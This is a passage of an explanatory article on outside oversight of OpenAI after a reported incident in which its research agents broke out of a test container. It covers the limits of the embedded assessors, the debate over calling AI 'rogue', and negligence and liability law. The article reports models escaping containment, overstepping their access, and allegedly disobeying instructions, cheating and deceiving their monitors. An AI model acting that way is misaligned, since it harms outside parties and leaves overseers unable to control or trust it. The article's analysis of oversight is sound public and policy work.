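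Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar "employee-like access" in September. In November the company announced agreements with four bodies.

| Assessor | Subject | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; restricted contact with employees |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
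| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

The terms are in some ways more generous than critics suggest. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that, depending on the task, assessors may see source code, training data and monitoring systems. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group takes no payment from OpenAI and will publicly report which access requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

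*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes two restrictions that would matter a great deal in a case like the Hugging Face attack. Transluce could not publish its results about an unreleased model like the one behind most of that attack. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, though Apollo may say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Some of the most important facts about July concerned who had seen the agents' message board and what they did about it, and talking to employees is an obvious way to find out. The blogger also notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

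Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. By early December, Nightingale researchers were warning that the limits might keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

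An assessor needs both technical skill and independence. The chance that the public learns of a serious problem is roughly the chance that the assessor finds it multiplied by the chance that the assessor can then report it. In a hypothetical example, if a highly skilled group finds 90% of problems but can report only 20% of those, the public learns of 18%. The result is the same for an independent but unskilled group that finds 20% and can report 90% of those. If a group finds 60% and can report 60% of those, the public learns of 36%.

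Real cases show both weaknesses. Even the skilled team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had to rely on AI agents. One member, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' analysis was often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones. An accountant without experience of such agents might have believed them. Goodfire has rare skill in looking inside models, but thezvi thinks its project resembles contract work for OpenAI. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders less reason to trust the company's claims.

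### Which decision does the blame hide?

The Hugging Face attack also started an argument about language. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, written for the legal site Lawfare, law professor Klonick (2026) argues that talk of "rogue" AI turned a company's failure into an advertisement for its product. Klonick objects that OpenAI described models so capable that they broke out, when it could have described how it had switched off safeguards and built a poor container. Klonick doesn't claim that OpenAI staged the attack. Hannes Cools, a media scholar, has also argued that talk of rogue models hides decisions by companies.

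Klonick fears that a mistaken account of the attack will lead to bad law. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems. Klonick would rather have independent audits of how companies contain their tests, security standards for those tests, mandatory incident reports, and liability for harm to outsiders. The dates of the attack support part of this criticism. OpenAI didn't trace the agents until 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and a kill switch doesn't help a company that doesn't know it needs to use it. However, the bill would also require incident reporting, which Klonick wants too.

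The article appeared eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, before most of the evidence about the models was public. Klonick concluded that the models escaped "because someone left the door open", and that Congress should regulate containment. Later evidence suggested that the models were also part of the problem, including the UK AI Security Institute's test, in which access was deliberately left open. Containment rules would have prevented the July break-ins, but they would do little for a customer who has to give an agent internet access to get any work done.

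Technical safety researchers can therefore make the opposite accusation. A phrase like "process failure" suggests that the company needs only to correct a setting and carry on, and it draws attention away from the earlier decision to build a system whose behaviour nobody could predict. The best example is Anthropic's July diagnosis of an operational failure, which the company had to revise in September. Some campaigners go much further. Klonick quotes Andrea Miotti of the nonprofit ControlAI, who responded to the attack by again calling for an international ban on superintelligent AI.

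Klonick blames companies for how they contained and monitored the model, while the safety researchers reply by blaming them for making it in the first place. A company could deserve both criticisms, and neither depends on blaming the model.

### Why a technical cause need not excuse the company

Courts are used to harms with several causes. In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this contributed to the harm, but not that it was the only cause. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

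California has written a similar principle into law. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, and foreseeability is central to his case. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair business practices, and wants a court to order changes and make it give up profits from those practices. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

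Bonta publicly dismisses "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blames OpenAI's culture, but the complaint says, according to the Associated Press, that OpenAI's models disobey instructions, cheat and try to deceive their monitors. These positions are consistent. The worse a company knows its model to be, the more care it should take, so evidence of misalignment counts against the developer in this lawsuit.

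In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI responds that the state has singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a risky defence because a problem that every lab has identified is hard to call unforeseeable. Common practice also doesn't settle what counts as reasonable care. In a 1932 American case, a storm sank two barges whose tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still held the tugs' owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

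The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed the idea as a formula. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the expected loss:

B < P × L

P is the probability of the harm and L is its size. Suppose monitoring a test costs $100,000 and an escape would do $50 million of damage. If the chance of an escape is 2%, the expected loss is $1 million and the company should pay for the monitor. If the chance is 0.01%, the expected loss is $5,000. A court may therefore need technical evidence about the model to decide whether the company behaved reasonably. Uncertainty about P matters much less when B, the cost of the precaution, is tiny, and OpenAI already had monitors it could have run on the July tests.

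Negligence law concerns precautions that a company could have taken, so it fits Klonick's criticism well. It fits the safety researchers' accusation less well, because a developer might take every known precaution and still release a model that does something nobody expected.

Stricter forms of liability cover some of these cases. Under a new EU directive, which applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, people harmed by defective software won't have to prove that its maker was careless. But the maker can often escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries can remove this defence. The defence becomes harder to use as researchers publish more. The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it and OpenAI's research model was never on the market.

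American courts also have a rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Anyone who carries on such an activity has to pay for the harm it causes, even if they took reasonable care, because the activity remains dangerous when everyone is careful. This rule comes closest to the safety researchers' accusation, since a company becomes liable by choosing to do the dangerous thing at all. To apply it to advanced AI, a court would need technical evidence to decide whether a significant danger remains even in a well-run laboratory.
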